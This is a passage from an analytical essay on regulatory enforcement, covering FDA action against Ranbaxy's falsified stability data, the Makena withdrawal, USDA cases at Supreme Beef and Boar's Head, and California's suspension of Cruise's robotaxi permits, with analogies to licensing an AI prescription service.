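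Inspectors found nothing wrong at Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant in northern India in December 2004. In February 2006, knowing where to look, they found that staff routinely discarded raw data and kept hundreds of drug samples in refrigerators without proper records. The samples were for stability tests, in which a company stores a drug at room temperature or warmer and checks at intervals whether it has broken down. Cold generally slows this breakdown, so a refrigerated sample may pass a test that the same drug would fail after sitting on a pharmacy shelf.

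In June 2006 the FDA told Ranbaxy that it would not consider new applications for drugs made at Paonta Sahib until the company corrected the problems. Drugs it had already approved stayed on sale. Ranbaxy then had its data audited, and the audit made matters worse. In the letter applying the Application Integrity Policy, the FDA (2009) listed what it had learned:

- The audit of pending applications found 2,257 wrong test dates and 1,385 wrong entries for test results. In 15 approved applications it found another 1,676 errors.
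- Ranbaxy had reported some tests as taking place after three, six and nine months when it had done them all on the same day or within a few days.
- In August 2006 the company corrected false test dates for two drugs, but afterwards it sent the FDA the false dates again.
- Production records from one unit at the site carried the signatures or initials of employees who had not been there on the dates shown.

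The error counts are hard to interpret because the letter does not give the number of entries checked. The other findings can be judged without that number. An honest laboratory does not do a nine-month test on the same day as the three-month test. The repeated false dates are perhaps the most telling, because Ranbaxy knew they were wrong when it repeated them. Like the bank weaknesses that the OCC once called persistent, they show a failure to correct a known problem.

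### Three and a half years

The FDA blocked imports of 30 drugs from the Paonta Sahib and Dewas plants in September 2008. Eban found that the agency had approved 11 of them after Thakur first contacted it. The FDA applied the Application Integrity Policy to Paonta Sahib on 25 February 2009, three and a half years after Thakur's first message.

The agency had enough evidence to apply the policy by the summer of 2006, when it knew about hundreds of badly recorded samples. The criminal investigation may have made officials more cautious than the policy required. The FDA agent handling Thakur's case wrote to him that "to lose on a technicality would be a crime in itself". Prosecutors have to consider that risk, but a regulator deciding whether to trust an application does not need proof that would satisfy a jury.

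It is harder to say when the FDA should have taken existing drugs off the market. False test results leave a drug without good evidence that it works as it should, but they do not prove that it is bad. The agency tested close to 100 samples of Ranbaxy's drugs. Its commissioner told Congress that they had met their specifications, which was not quite true, because an acne drug called Sotret had broken down well before its expiry date. David Nelson, a congressional investigator, argued that Ranbaxy should have had to recall every drug and submit every application again. That might have removed many sound medicines. But the FDA blocked new imports of 30 drugs without recalling the stocks already in American pharmacies, and that distinction is difficult to defend.

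### One plant or the whole company

The 2009 order covered applications containing data from Paonta Sahib, whichever drug they concerned. Ranbaxy could still seek approval for drugs using data from its other sites. FDAnews' *Ranbaxy Compliance Issues Lead FDA to Halt Application Reviews* quotes FDA official Deborah Autor saying that the company could either withdraw each affected application or submit it to a validity assessment.

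This limit mattered most for Ranbaxy's copy of Lipitor, a widely used cholesterol drug. As the first company to challenge the patent, Ranbaxy stood to have the generic market to itself for six months. It had planned to make the drug at an Indian plant that the FDA later blacklisted, according to Eban. The FDA let it switch production to an American plant and approved the drug in November 2011. Ranbaxy sold $600 million of the drug in six months. A year after approval, it recalled millions of pills because some contained tiny glass particles.

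An FDA spokesman told Eban that the agency had to judge applications plant by plant. There is a good argument for that, since plants can have different managers, equipment and records, and a ban on the whole company would have blocked drugs with sound data. The glass particles were also a manufacturing fault, so they do not show that the data behind the application were false.

But the 1991 policy allows a wider order when the wrongdoing may extend further, and by February 2009 there were strong signs that it did. The FDA had already blocked drugs from Dewas, and Thakur had described fraud throughout the company. Later events supported his account. The FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists a warning to a New York plant in December 2009 and bans on supplies from two more Indian plants, Mohali in 2013 and Toansa in 2014. The FDA would probably have done better to require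 an outside audit of data from every Ranbaxy site while continuing to review applications whose data passed.

### What Ranbaxy had to do to regain trust

In January 2012 Ranbaxy accepted a court order without admitting the government's allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* describes further fabrications, including test results for samples that did not exist.

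The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012) distinguishes between two kinds of bad data. Ranbaxy generally had to withdraw an application if it contained even one untrue statement that could have affected the FDA's decision. Lesser irregularities had to form a pattern, meaning they were frequent or similar enough to cast doubt on the data, and the FDA then had to decide whether the pattern affected approval. A few errors could count if they were alike, since similar errors are less likely to be accidental.

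Before the FDA would resume reviewing data from Paonta Sahib, Ranbaxy had to complete several steps:

1. Hire an independent expert, who would interview current and former employees, establish when the false data began and identify the managers in charge at the time.
2. Have that expert audit every affected application under a plan the FDA had accepted, with the reports going to the company and the agency simultaneously.
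3. Withdraw applications that failed the audit.
4. Remove anyone who had knowingly directed or condoned the wrongdoing from authority over matters that the FDA regulates.
5. Write and carry out a plan to prevent false data in future, which the FDA could check by inspecting the plant.

Any application still unaudited after four years would lapse. Ranbaxy also had to satisfy the FDA about its manufacturing before it could resume making drugs at the plant for the American market. Outside auditors would then visit for at least five years. Ranbaxy could have to pay up to $3 million for each new false statement, according to Fierce Pharma's *Department of Justice files consent decree of permanent injunction against Ranbaxy*. *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations* (Gaffney, 2012) reported that by August 2012 the FDA had withdrawn 27 generic drug applications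 at Ranbaxy's request.

Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in May 2013 to seven felonies, three for violating drug law and four for making false statements to the FDA, according to BioSpace's *Ranbaxy Laboratories Pays $500 Million to Settle Long-Running Production Scandal*. It agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million for civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Prosecutors charged no executives, and Thakur, the whistleblower, received more than $48 million. The FDA had stopped trusting the Paonta Sahib data four years before the plea, without waiting for a conviction.

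The plant has never regained that trust and remains on the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* more than seventeen years after the order. The agency believes five of the eleven listed firms are out of business. Other firms have been removed from the list, Diagnostic Products Corporation after about eighteen months and Hill Dermaceuticals after about ten years. A plant that passes inspection can also fall out of compliance again. The FDA let Ranbaxy's Mohali plant, by then owned by Sun Pharma, resume operations in 2017, but sent it another letter about non-compliance in 2023.

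### Repeatedly or deliberately

A parallel FDA rule, 21 CFR 312.70, lets the agency disqualify a doctor who runs drug trials and has "repeatedly or deliberately" broken the rules for trials or submitted false information in a required report. The agency first sends the researcher a written notice and a chance to explain. If it rejects the explanation, the researcher can have a hearing, after which the commissioner decides. A disqualified researcher cannot run trials of any product the FDA regulates, and the agency checks whether the remaining data still support earlier applications that used that person's work.

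The FDA can act against a researcher for either deliberate or repeated failures. A single false report is enough if the researcher made it deliberately, but the FDA then has to prove the researcher's state of mind. Repeated failures are easier to prove. If a doctor fails to record side effects in patient after patient, the FDA can prove the repetition from the files, without deciding whether the doctor was dishonest, overworked or incompetent. Patients and later users of the drug face much the same danger whatever the reason.

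A similar rule would suit the prescription service, because the regulator could act after the fourth dangerous renewal without proving that the company had lied about its earlier fixes. However, the FDA's rule does not specify how many failures are enough or adjust for the size of a trial. Two missed entries among thousands could satisfy the word "repeatedly", so the rule depends on officials to ignore trivial lapses. A disqualified researcher can return after giving adequate assurances of future compliance, a much vaguer condition than those Ranbaxy faced.

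### Makena's failed trial

Unlike Ranbaxy, Makena's maker had not falsified anything. In February 2011, the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval for women who were carrying one baby and had previously given birth too early without a medical cause. Accelerated approval allows a drug for a serious condition onto the market on evidence that it is reasonably likely to help, provided that the company later confirms the benefit. Early evidence showed that fewer women taking Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, but the company still had to show that their babies were healthier.

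The confirmatory trial failed in 2019. The table gives the share of women in each trial who gave birth early.

| | Original trial | Confirmatory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 463 | 1,708 |
| Birth before 37 weeks, Makena | 36 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Birth before 37 weeks, placebo | 55 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Birth before 35 weeks, Makena | 21 per cent | 11.0 per cent |
| Birth before 35 weeks, placebo | 31 per cent | 11.5 per cent |

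About 5 per cent of newborns in each group of the confirmatory trial died or had serious complications. For births before 35 weeks, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 29 per cent reduction in risk to a 26 per cent increase, so a modest benefit from Makena remained possible.

The FDA did not have to rule out that possibility. Under section 506(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it may withdraw an accelerated approval if the required study fails to verify the expected benefit. The agency also concluded that the evidence as a whole no longer showed that Makena worked. The company had taken on the burden of confirming the benefit when it accepted early approval, and it still bore that burden when the result was uncertain.

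Covis, which had acquired the drug's previous seller, argued that the confirmatory trial had studied the wrong women. About three in five lived in Russia or Ukraine, and most had a lower risk of early birth than the American women in the original trial. This was a plausible explanation for the trials' different results, but FDA analyses found no convincing benefit among higher-risk women either. Covis wanted to keep Makena on sale, if necessary only for a narrower group at high risk, while it ran another study. Continued sales would have made that study harder to run, since few women would risk receiving a placebo if their doctor could prescribe the drug.

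The FDA's outside advisers voted only 9–7 for withdrawal in October 2019. The agency formally proposed it a year later, and Covis exercised its right to a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The advisers then voted 14–1 against leaving the drug on the market. In April 2023 the commissioner and the chief scientist ordered the withdrawal, effective immediately. The FDA took four years to act on a trial whose main result had not changed, while women kept receiving weekly injections that carried risks such as blood clots. A hearing was reasonable because the first vote was close, but it should not have taken two years to arrange.

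Congress changed the procedure in December 2022, too late to affect Makena's case. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies have to report on the trial's progress about every six months. Instead of the old hearing, a company facing withdrawal gets a written explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal. The public can comment, and the company can ask for advice from an outside committee if none has already considered the issue. Failure to verify a drug's benefit is still a ground for withdrawal, so the law shortened the process without reducing what the FDA has to prove.

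A regulator could license an AI capability in the same way. Before the prescription service launched, the regulator and the company would agree on a study and the result that would count as failure. If the study produced that result, the regulator could withdraw permission without finding misconduct or arguing over whether four errors make a pattern.

### Suspension for an imminent hazard

The Secretary of Health and Human Services can immediately suspend a drug's approval on finding an "imminent hazard to the public health", but must then offer the company an expedited hearing. The Secretary cannot delegate this decision to the FDA. Under FDA regulations, the danger must be serious enough to need correction before a hearing can finish, but the expected injury need not have occurred.

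Joseph Califano, then the secretary of the department's predecessor, used the power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. He considered how severe and likely the harm was, how stopping the drug would affect patients, whether the FDA would probably win the full case, and whether anything less would protect the public. He still gave doctors about three months to move patients to other treatments. A federal court upheld the order in *Forsham v. Califano*.

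For more than forty years afterwards, no secretary used the power against another drug. Companies usually withdraw a product themselves once a serious danger is clear, as Merck did with the painkiller Vioxx in 2004. The power would have been a poor fit for Makena, whose main problem was a lack of benefit. It would also have been a poor fit for most of Ranbaxy's drugs, because the FDA doubted their data but had little proof that they were hurting people.

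## Food inspectors: Supreme Beef and the Boar's Head plant

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) can stop a meat plant much faster than the FDA can withdraw a drug, because it only has to remove its inspectors. Under the Federal Meat Inspection Act, a company can't sell even clean meat without a mark showing that government inspectors passed it. USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) provides the inspectors, so a plant that loses them has to close. In September 2026 a North Carolina firm recalled 167,639 pounds of pork, beef and goat that it had produced without inspection and labelled with a fake mark, according to Food Safety News' *More than 83 tons of meat recalled because of fake inspections* (2026).

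The FDA regulates most other food. It does not keep inspectors in each factory, but since 2011 it has had the power to suspend the registration a food facility needs to sell its products.

Two USDA cases show different mistakes in counting failures. In 1999 the department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) tried to close Supreme Beef, a Texas company that had failed three sets of tests for Salmonella, but the courts ruled that the tests did not show the plant was at fault. At a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, inspectors recorded dozens of failures that were plainly the plant's fault, but FSIS did not suspend inspection until people had begun dying in an outbreak.

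### Three failed sets of tests

In 1996 FSIS required meat plants to write and follow plans for controlling harmful bacteria. It tested the plants' finished products for Salmonella to check that the plans worked. The limit for raw ground beef was 7.5 per cent of samples, which FSIS had calculated as the national average. If a plant failed three sets of tests in a row, the third failure counted under the regulations as proof that the plant had not kept conditions sanitary, and FSIS would suspend inspection. This defined a pattern of failure far more exactly than the Texas Medical Board's rules did when it investigated Duntsch.

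Supreme Beef failed its first set, which began in November 1998, with 47 per cent of samples positive. FSIS told it to take immediate action. According to the appeal ruling in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001), the company described the steps it had taken and asked for more time before the next set. FSIS agreed and began the second set in April 1999, when 20.8 per cent of samples were positive. The company objected that its own tests on parallel samples had found only 7.5 per cent positive, but FSIS rejected the appeal.

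FSIS then offered another 60 days because Supreme Beef had promised to install a very hot water supply on its cutting lines. It withdrew the offer when it learned the company was only considering the work. The third set of tests began in August, and within five weeks the plant was again on course to fail. On 19 October FSIS gave the company six days to show that its controls were adequate. Supreme Beef promised to meet the standard within 180 days but did not explain how. The company sued on the day the inspectors were due to leave, and a district court ordered them to stay.

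### How often a plant would fail by chance

Each set for ground beef consisted of 53 samples, and a plant passed if at most five were positive. If a proportion *p* of the plant's beef is contaminated and the samples are independent, the chance of exactly *k* positives is

C(53, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁵³⁻ᵏ,

where C(53, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from 53. For a plant exactly at the 7.5 per cent standard, the chances of zero, one, two, three, four and five positives are 1.6, 6.9, 14.5, 20.0, 20.3 and 16.1 per cent. They add up to about 80 per cent, so the plant fails roughly one set in five. The chance that it fails three in a row is 0.205 × 0.205 × 0.205, or about 0.9 per cent.

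| True contamination rate | Chance of passing one set | Chance of failing three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 per cent | 80 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 56 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 17 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 3 per cent | 91 per cent |

One failed set is therefore weak evidence that a plant exceeds the standard, but three in a row are strong evidence. The rule also remains fairly reliable under repeated testing, which makes an ordinary significance test unreliable. A plant at exactly 7.5 per cent would take about 146 sets, on average, to fail three in a row. The tradeoff is that the rule is lenient towards moderately bad plants. A plant with twice the permitted contamination has a 44 per cent chance of passing at least one of its first three sets, and any pass restarts the count.

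Supreme Beef's results were too bad to be explained by chance. The 47 per cent in the first set matches 25 positives out of 53 samples, and the 20.8 per cent in the second matches 11. At a true rate of 7.5 per cent, a plant would get 11 or more positives only about once in 600 sets. Bad results would be somewhat more common than this if samples came from the same contaminated batch, because they would not be independent. Nobody settled why the company's own laboratory had found so much less Salmonella. The company's main defence, which did not depend on either point, was that the bacteria had arrived in the meat it bought.

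### Why the court blocked the suspension

FSIS relied on a part of the Act that covers meat "prepared, packed, or held under insanitary conditions" that may have "rendered" it injurious to health. The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals based its December 2001 ruling mainly on the word "rendered", which it read to mean that something in the plant had to make the meat worse. The law therefore did not cover bacteria that were already in the meat when it arrived.

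Supreme Beef made its product from trimmings, which it said carried more Salmonella than other cuts, and USDA did not dispute this. The Dallas Observer's *Sour Victory* reports that the plant was by all indications clean, and that the Salmonella was in meat USDA had already approved. FSIS tested only the beef leaving the plant, so it could not determine how much contamination the plant had added.

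USDA replied that there was no real distinction, because grinding spreads bacteria from infected meat to clean meat. The court rejected this too. Because ordinary cooking kills Salmonella, its presence in raw beef did not make the meat injurious under the law, and neither could spreading it. USDA might have got further if it had shown that Salmonella indicated more dangerous bacteria, but it never claimed that.

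CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported that the decision left USDA without the power to close plants for exceeding the standard. Dan Glickman, then the agriculture secretary, had attacked the district court's ruling to the same effect in May 2000. His *Statement by Secretary of Agriculture Dan Glickman on Supreme Beef Decision* (2000) credited the standard with helping to cut Salmonella on raw meat and poultry by up to half, and said virtually all plants had met it. Supreme Beef gained little from winning, because it had filed for bankruptcy in September 2000 and was in liquidation by the time of the appeal ruling.

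### Which failures belong to the operator

The court had found a real flaw in the test, which measured contamination in the finished beef but not how much of it the plant had added. Suppose one grinder buys meat of which 20 per cent is contaminated and adds no contamination, while another buys meat at 1 per cent and sells it at 7 per cent. The first will almost certainly fail three sets in a row, while the second will usually pass even though it increased contamination sevenfold. Testing the meat when it arrives as well as when it leaves would show which plant is dirty, but taking more samples of the finished beef would not.

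A count of failures is evidence against an operator only if the operator controls what the regulator counts, but that control can extend beyond the operator's own premises. The Salmonella came in with the trimmings, which Supreme Beef chose to buy. FSIS had pointed out in 1996 that grinders could set contamination limits in their contracts with suppliers. If nearly every other plant met the standard, as Glickman said, cleaner meat was probably available. The court's reading of the statute is persuasive, but a legislature could reasonably hold a grinder responsible for what it buys.

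The prescription service in the first section raises the same problem. Suppose two of its four dangerous renewals happened because clinics had sent incomplete lists of the patients' medicines. The regulator should still count a failure if the company could have noticed that the list was missing or years out of date, because it could then have refused to renew. If the list looked complete and recent, the renewal is only weak evidence about the service. To distinguish these cases, the regulator needs the record as the company received it, just as FSIS needed tests of the incoming beef.

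Congress dealt with this question when it gave the FDA the power to suspend a food facility's registration. The FDA can do so if the facility's food has a reasonable probability of causing serious illness or death. It can suspend the registration of the facility that caused the danger, or of one that only packed, received or held the food if that facility knew of the danger or had reason to know. The facility can have an informal hearing within two business days of the suspension order, and if the FDA decides that the suspension is still necessary, the facility must submit a plan to correct the problem.

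The FDA first used the power in November 2012, against Sunland, a New Mexico peanut butter maker whose products had made 42 people ill with Salmonella. The agency found that Sunland had shipped at least part of eight lots in which its own tests had detected the bacteria. Those results tied the failures to the company much more clearly than FSIS's tests had for Supreme Beef, because they showed what Sunland knew when it shipped.

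### What inspectors recorded at Jarratt

The Boar's Head plant in Jarratt made ham, bologna, liverwurst and other meats that people eat without further cooking. The main danger in such food is *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that can grow in a refrigerator and survive for long periods on dirty equipment. Some plants treat the finished meat to kill the bacterium or slow its growth, but this plant relied on cleaning alone.

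*Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak* (Beach, 2026) traces dozens of problems at the plant to at least 2019, including repeated reports of standing and dripping water. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), inspectors found live beetles, food residue on the floor of the liverwurst room and thick build-up on equipment in autumn 2022. They told the managers to correct these violations, and the plant kept running.

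Meat+Poultry reports that inspectors filed 69 noncompliance records, the FSIS term for recorded violations, between 1 August 2023 and 2 August 2024, a few days after the plant closed. On nine dates between February and July 2024, inspectors checking the plant before work began found residue on surfaces or equipment that staff should have cleaned. Inspectors also found mould, insects, and blood leaking onto a floor. On 6 July, water was dripping from a previously sealed part of the ceiling.

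Supreme Beef's defence would not have worked for the Boar's Head plant, because no supplier was responsible for the dirty equipment or the leaking ceiling, and the plant could have corrected both. The repeated residue and the failed ceiling repair also suggest that the plant was dealing with individual problems without fixing their causes.

The total of 69 is harder to interpret. Inspectors make many checks, and there is more to find in a large, old plant than in a small one. FSIS regulates about 2,600 plants that make ready-to-eat meat and has not said how many had similar records. Augusta Free Press cites a lawyer who sues food companies and called the conditions the worst he had seen in three decades, but his opinion can't replace a comparison with other plants. The return of the same fault after each correction is better evidence than the total, and it can be judged without that comparison.

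### From the outbreak to the suspension

FSIS began investigating on 12 July 2024, after health officials linked a group of Listeria infections to sliced deli meat. On 25 July Maryland's health department confirmed Listeria in a package of liverwurst from the Jarratt plant, collected from a shop. The package was unopened, so the shop's slicer could not have contaminated it. FSIS suspended inspection of the liverwurst line the same day.

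Genetic sequencing then matched the bacteria in the package to the strain that was making people ill. FSIS also found Listeria on a pallet jack that moved between the raw and ready-to-eat areas. On 29 July it suspended every production line at the plant, and the next day Boar's Head expanded its recall to more than 7 million pounds of meat. FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) records 61 people known to have been infected, of whom 60 went to hospital and ten died.

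FSIS acted within hours of getting the unopened package, and it extended its order from one product line to the whole plant as more evidence came in. The mistake was waiting for proof like that package, because investigators usually don't look for contaminated meat in shops until someone has eaten it.

FSIS's own tests were unlikely to find it sooner. The agency sampled Jarratt's products once a month, the highest frequency in its routine programme, and missed the problem. Even if one package in 20 had been contaminated, there would have been a 54 per cent chance that all 12 monthly samples in a year came back negative. In late July, with an outbreak under way, investigators took 81 samples at the plant, 20 of them from products, and only the one from the pallet jack was positive.

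Consumer complaints gave no warning either. Beach quotes an October 2024 FSIS report that still listed none about the plant in the past year. People who fall ill with Listeria rarely know which meal caused it. The sanitation records were therefore the only early warning, and they could show that the plant was dangerous but not that any particular package was.

### The rule on repeated violations

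FSIS could act without finding a contaminated package. *Rules of Practice* (1999), part 500 of the Code of Federal Regulations' volume on animal products, allows an inspector to hold back meat, reject equipment or stop a line as soon as conditions are insanitary. FSIS can also suspend inspection of all or part of a plant.

FSIS can suspend a plant without warning on grounds that include shipping adulterated meat, having no written plan for controlling hazards, threatening an inspector, and keeping the plant so dirty that the product is or would be contaminated. It must give notice before suspending a plant that has failed to maintain sanitary conditions "due to multiple or recurring noncompliances", or whose hazard controls are inadequate for the same reason. The plant normally has three business days to contest the reasons or explain how it will comply.

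If FSIS goes ahead, the plant can appeal and ask for an expedited hearing. FSIS can also put a suspension on hold and let the plant operate under agreed conditions. To end the permission altogether, FSIS has to file a complaint to withdraw the plant's grant of inspection, which leads to a formal hearing.

The rule does not specify how many violations are "multiple", over what period they must occur or how similar they must be to count as "recurring". It also does not adjust for the number of inspections. FSIS could therefore have acted against Jarratt early. The earliest recalled meat was produced on 10 May 2024. By that date, inspectors had found leftover residue before production on five days since the start of February, which is recurrence on any ordinary reading. A notice then would have given Boar's Head three days to produce a credible plan, with little burden on the company if the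 plant had turned out to be safe.

But because the rule sets no threshold for the number of violations, officials were never required to send the notice. Supreme Beef's third failed set had triggered enforcement automatically. At Jarratt, an official would have had to decide that, with the latest dirty machine, there were now enough violations to justify the notice.

### Why nobody added up the records

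In September 2024 Senator Richard Blumenthal asked USDA's inspector general to investigate how the department had handled the repeated violations, of which his letter (2024) cites 69. The inspector general opened a review the following month (Henderson, *Following Deadly Listeria Outbreak, USDA Launches Internal Investigation*, 2024). More than two years later, the inspector general's office seems to have published no findings. The public safety section of USDA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, describes three animal-fighting cases and does not mention Jarratt. Bill Marler, a lawyer for food-poisoning victims, requested the government's records on the plant in June 2026. He reports in *I Asked USDA Where the Boar's Head Criminal Investigation Stands* (2026) that the 78 pages he received do not mention the review.

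The best available explanation therefore comes from FSIS's own review, which found "a pattern of conditions" at Jarratt that raised the risk of Listeria. Each time inspectors recorded a violation, the plant had to restore sanitary conditions, which resolved the record. FSIS says inspectors should also have considered whether the violations together pointed to a failure of the whole system, and that they needed better training and tools to do so. The inspectors worked for Virginia's agriculture department, which staffed the plant under an agreement with FSIS, but they had the same training and duties as federal inspectors.

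This account is plausible but rather convenient for the agency, because it blames the most junior people involved. Federal officials had looked at the whole plant in 2022, and Marler writes that they warned of an "imminent threat" to public health. Yet the federal assessment quoted in his *Has FSIS been "asleep at the switch" since 2022?* found that the violations could affect the plant's ability to produce safe food if it did not deal with them adequately, and concluded, "No follow up visit is necessary."

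FSIS also had a computer system that produced a monthly list of plants with high rates of public health violations, to help district offices choose which ones to examine. FSIS did not say in its review whether Jarratt was on the list. Either the plant was listed and officials ignored the warning, or it was not listed because the system tracked the wrong things. An inspector general could find out which, and until one does, better training for inspectors is an incomplete remedy.

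### Changes in 2025 and 2026

As of July 2026, the latest amendment to part 500 dated from October 2022, before the outbreak. The rule still sets no number for "multiple or recurring," and it still lists failing the Salmonella standard as a ground for suspension, twenty-four years after the Supreme Beef ruling.

The agency has instead changed how it collects and reviews evidence. Inspectors at every ready-to-eat plant now check weekly for specific signs of Listeria risk, such as condensation, roof leaks, new construction and positive results from the company's own tests. District offices review the results for problems that affect a whole plant. When an in-depth assessment finds such problems, a supervisor is supposed to return in person, which should prevent a repeat of how the 2022 assessment ended.

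FSIS laboratories also began testing for all Listeria species in 2025, because harmless species thrive in the same places as the dangerous one and their presence shows that cleaning has failed. FSIS already compared violations separately for plants that only process meat and plants that also slaughter animals. For the 2026 financial year, FSIS (2025) split the slaughter plants further, into those handling meat, poultry or both. This makes a high violation count at a slaughter plant somewhat better evidence about the operator, but it changes little for plants that only process meat.

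In June 2026 FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) announced a small pilot in which inspectors swab surfaces inside plants when they collect product samples. Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS to Roll Out Listeria Environmental Sampling Program Nationwide at RTE Facilities* reports that the agency plans to extend the pilot nationwide. Swabbing should help, since the only positive sample investigators took at Jarratt came from equipment. Beach (2026), in *USDA to expand testing at deli counters*, reports that the USDA also plans to expand testing in shops. Listeria in a ham opened at a shop could have come from the factory or the shop's slicer, so FSIS would need results from unopened packages before it could hold the factory responsible.

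FSIS lifted the Jarratt plant's suspension on 18 July 2025, almost a year after imposing it, according to Particle News. Federal inspectors took over from Virginia's, and the plant reopened in February 2026. Boar's Head has stopped making liverwurst. But inspection records from the first half of 2025 describe meat residue, blocked drains and poor hygiene at other Boar's Head plants in three states. Because the suspension applied to only one plant, it gave the company a stronger reason to clean that plant than to find out why the same violations kept appearing elsewhere.

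## Robotaxis: Cruise's suspended permits and Waymo's school bus violations

A company normally runs the same software in all its robotaxis, or driverless taxis. If one car makes a dangerous decision, the others would probably make it too in the same situation. A regulator can therefore learn a good deal about a fleet from one failure, whereas dirty equipment at one Boar's Head plant was only weak evidence about the company's other plants. The regulator still can't tell from one failure how often that situation arises.

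California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has licensed driverless cars since 2018. A company needs one permit to test them on public roads and another, the deployment permit, to offer them to the public. In October 2023 the DMV suspended both permits for Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, kept passing stopped school buses after the company announced a fix, and no authority there stopped them.

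### Half the fleet

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless trips anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The next evening about ten Cruise cars stopped in one neighbourhood and blocked traffic. On 17 August a Cruise car with a passenger collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the passenger went to hospital. A day later the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night while the DMV investigated.

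The DMV needed Cruise's agreement because the 2018 rules let it suspend or revoke a permit but gave it no express power to order a smaller fleet. Cruise had good reason to accept, since a suspension would have hurt it more. Unlike the Wells Fargo cap, the smaller fleet gave the public some direct protection. But the remaining cars drove the same way as before, and the next serious failure came about six weeks later.

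### The collision on 2 October

According to the California DMV's (2023) order suspending Cruise's driverless testing permit, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk at about 9.30 p.m., and the pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped. It then began to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour before its final stop. Cruise later explained that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which a car should normally move out of traffic.

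Cruise's representatives met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the order, the video they showed ended at the first stop, and they did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV found out from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. It suspended the permits on 24 October.

### Which ground carried the suspension

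The DMV gave two reasons for suspending the testing permit. It wrote that the second movement indicated that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. It also wrote that Cruise's omission had hindered the agency's evaluation of the cars and so put the public at risk.

The DMV's written reasons relied more on the car's behaviour. The regulation required an immediate suspension if the safety of people on the road demanded one, and the DMV invoked that clause because of the dragging. "May lack" is a modest claim, and one incident could support it, since any car with the same software would presumably have pulled over too. The car had been operating under the deployment permit, but the DMV applied the inference to the testing permit as well because the test cars might share the fault. It stopped the test cars until it could decide whether they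 were safe, which is the proper use of an interim suspension. On the same day, it went further on the deployment permit, announcing that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise left the dragging out of its account of the crash, and that omission probably led the DMV to stop all of its driverless cars instead of ordering a narrower restriction. When Cruise recalled its software in November, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about five million miles. A regulator that believed such a figure could have ordered Cruise to disable the pull-over manoeuvre after collisions and let a small fleet keep running. But the omission gave the DMV reason to doubt what Cruise reported. Ranbaxy's false test dates similarly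 led the FDA to stop reviewing all applications with data from the plant.

Lawyers hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the whole video for officials, but a poor internet connection had interfered and nobody had described the dragging aloud. If so, the omission was less deliberate than it first looked. However, the DMV had not based its order on intent, and it faced the same difficulty whether or not the omission was deliberate.

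Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not have lifted the suspension. To resume driverless testing, it had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. The DMV set no standard for judging this and no date. The DMV only suspended the permits, although some later accounts describe them as revoked. The difference mattered little in the end, because Cruise had not regained its driverless permits in California when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

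In May 2022, the DMV revoked Pony.ai's permit for testing with safety drivers on board because the company had failed to monitor those drivers' records. It had already suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit after a car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021, injuring nobody. The DMV could prove the monitoring failure from documents, while assessing the safety of Cruise's software required expert judgment.

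### The 2026 rules

California adopted new rules in April 2026. The deployment rules, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, let the DMV impose "incremental enforcement measures" when a problem does not require full suspension or revocation. The DMV can reduce the number of cars in an area, limit the places, types of road, weather or hours in which they run, or require a person to be in the car. With this power, it could have ordered the August 2023 reduction without asking Cruise to agree.

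The rules provide for orders after notice and for immediate orders. The table shows the main differences.

| | Order after notice | Immediate order |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds include | Breaking the rules, submitting misleading information, ignoring a request for information, posing an "unreasonable risk" | Misrepresenting safety information, using undisclosed functions, having an open federal recall of the driving system, posing an "imminent hazard" |
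| Notice | 30 days | None |
| Deadline for requesting a hearing | 10 days | 5 days |
| Timing of the hearing | Before the order takes effect | Within 21 days of the request, with the order in force |

The 21-day limit gives companies the prompt hearing that New York failed to assure the racehorse trainer in *Barry v. Barchi*. The DMV's director or a department employee conducts the hearing, so it is not especially independent. After an immediate suspension or revocation, the company must "show cause" why the order should not stand, so it carries the burden that normally falls on a regulator. The text does not assign the burden when the immediate order is only a restriction, and it includes no standard of proof for any of these orders.

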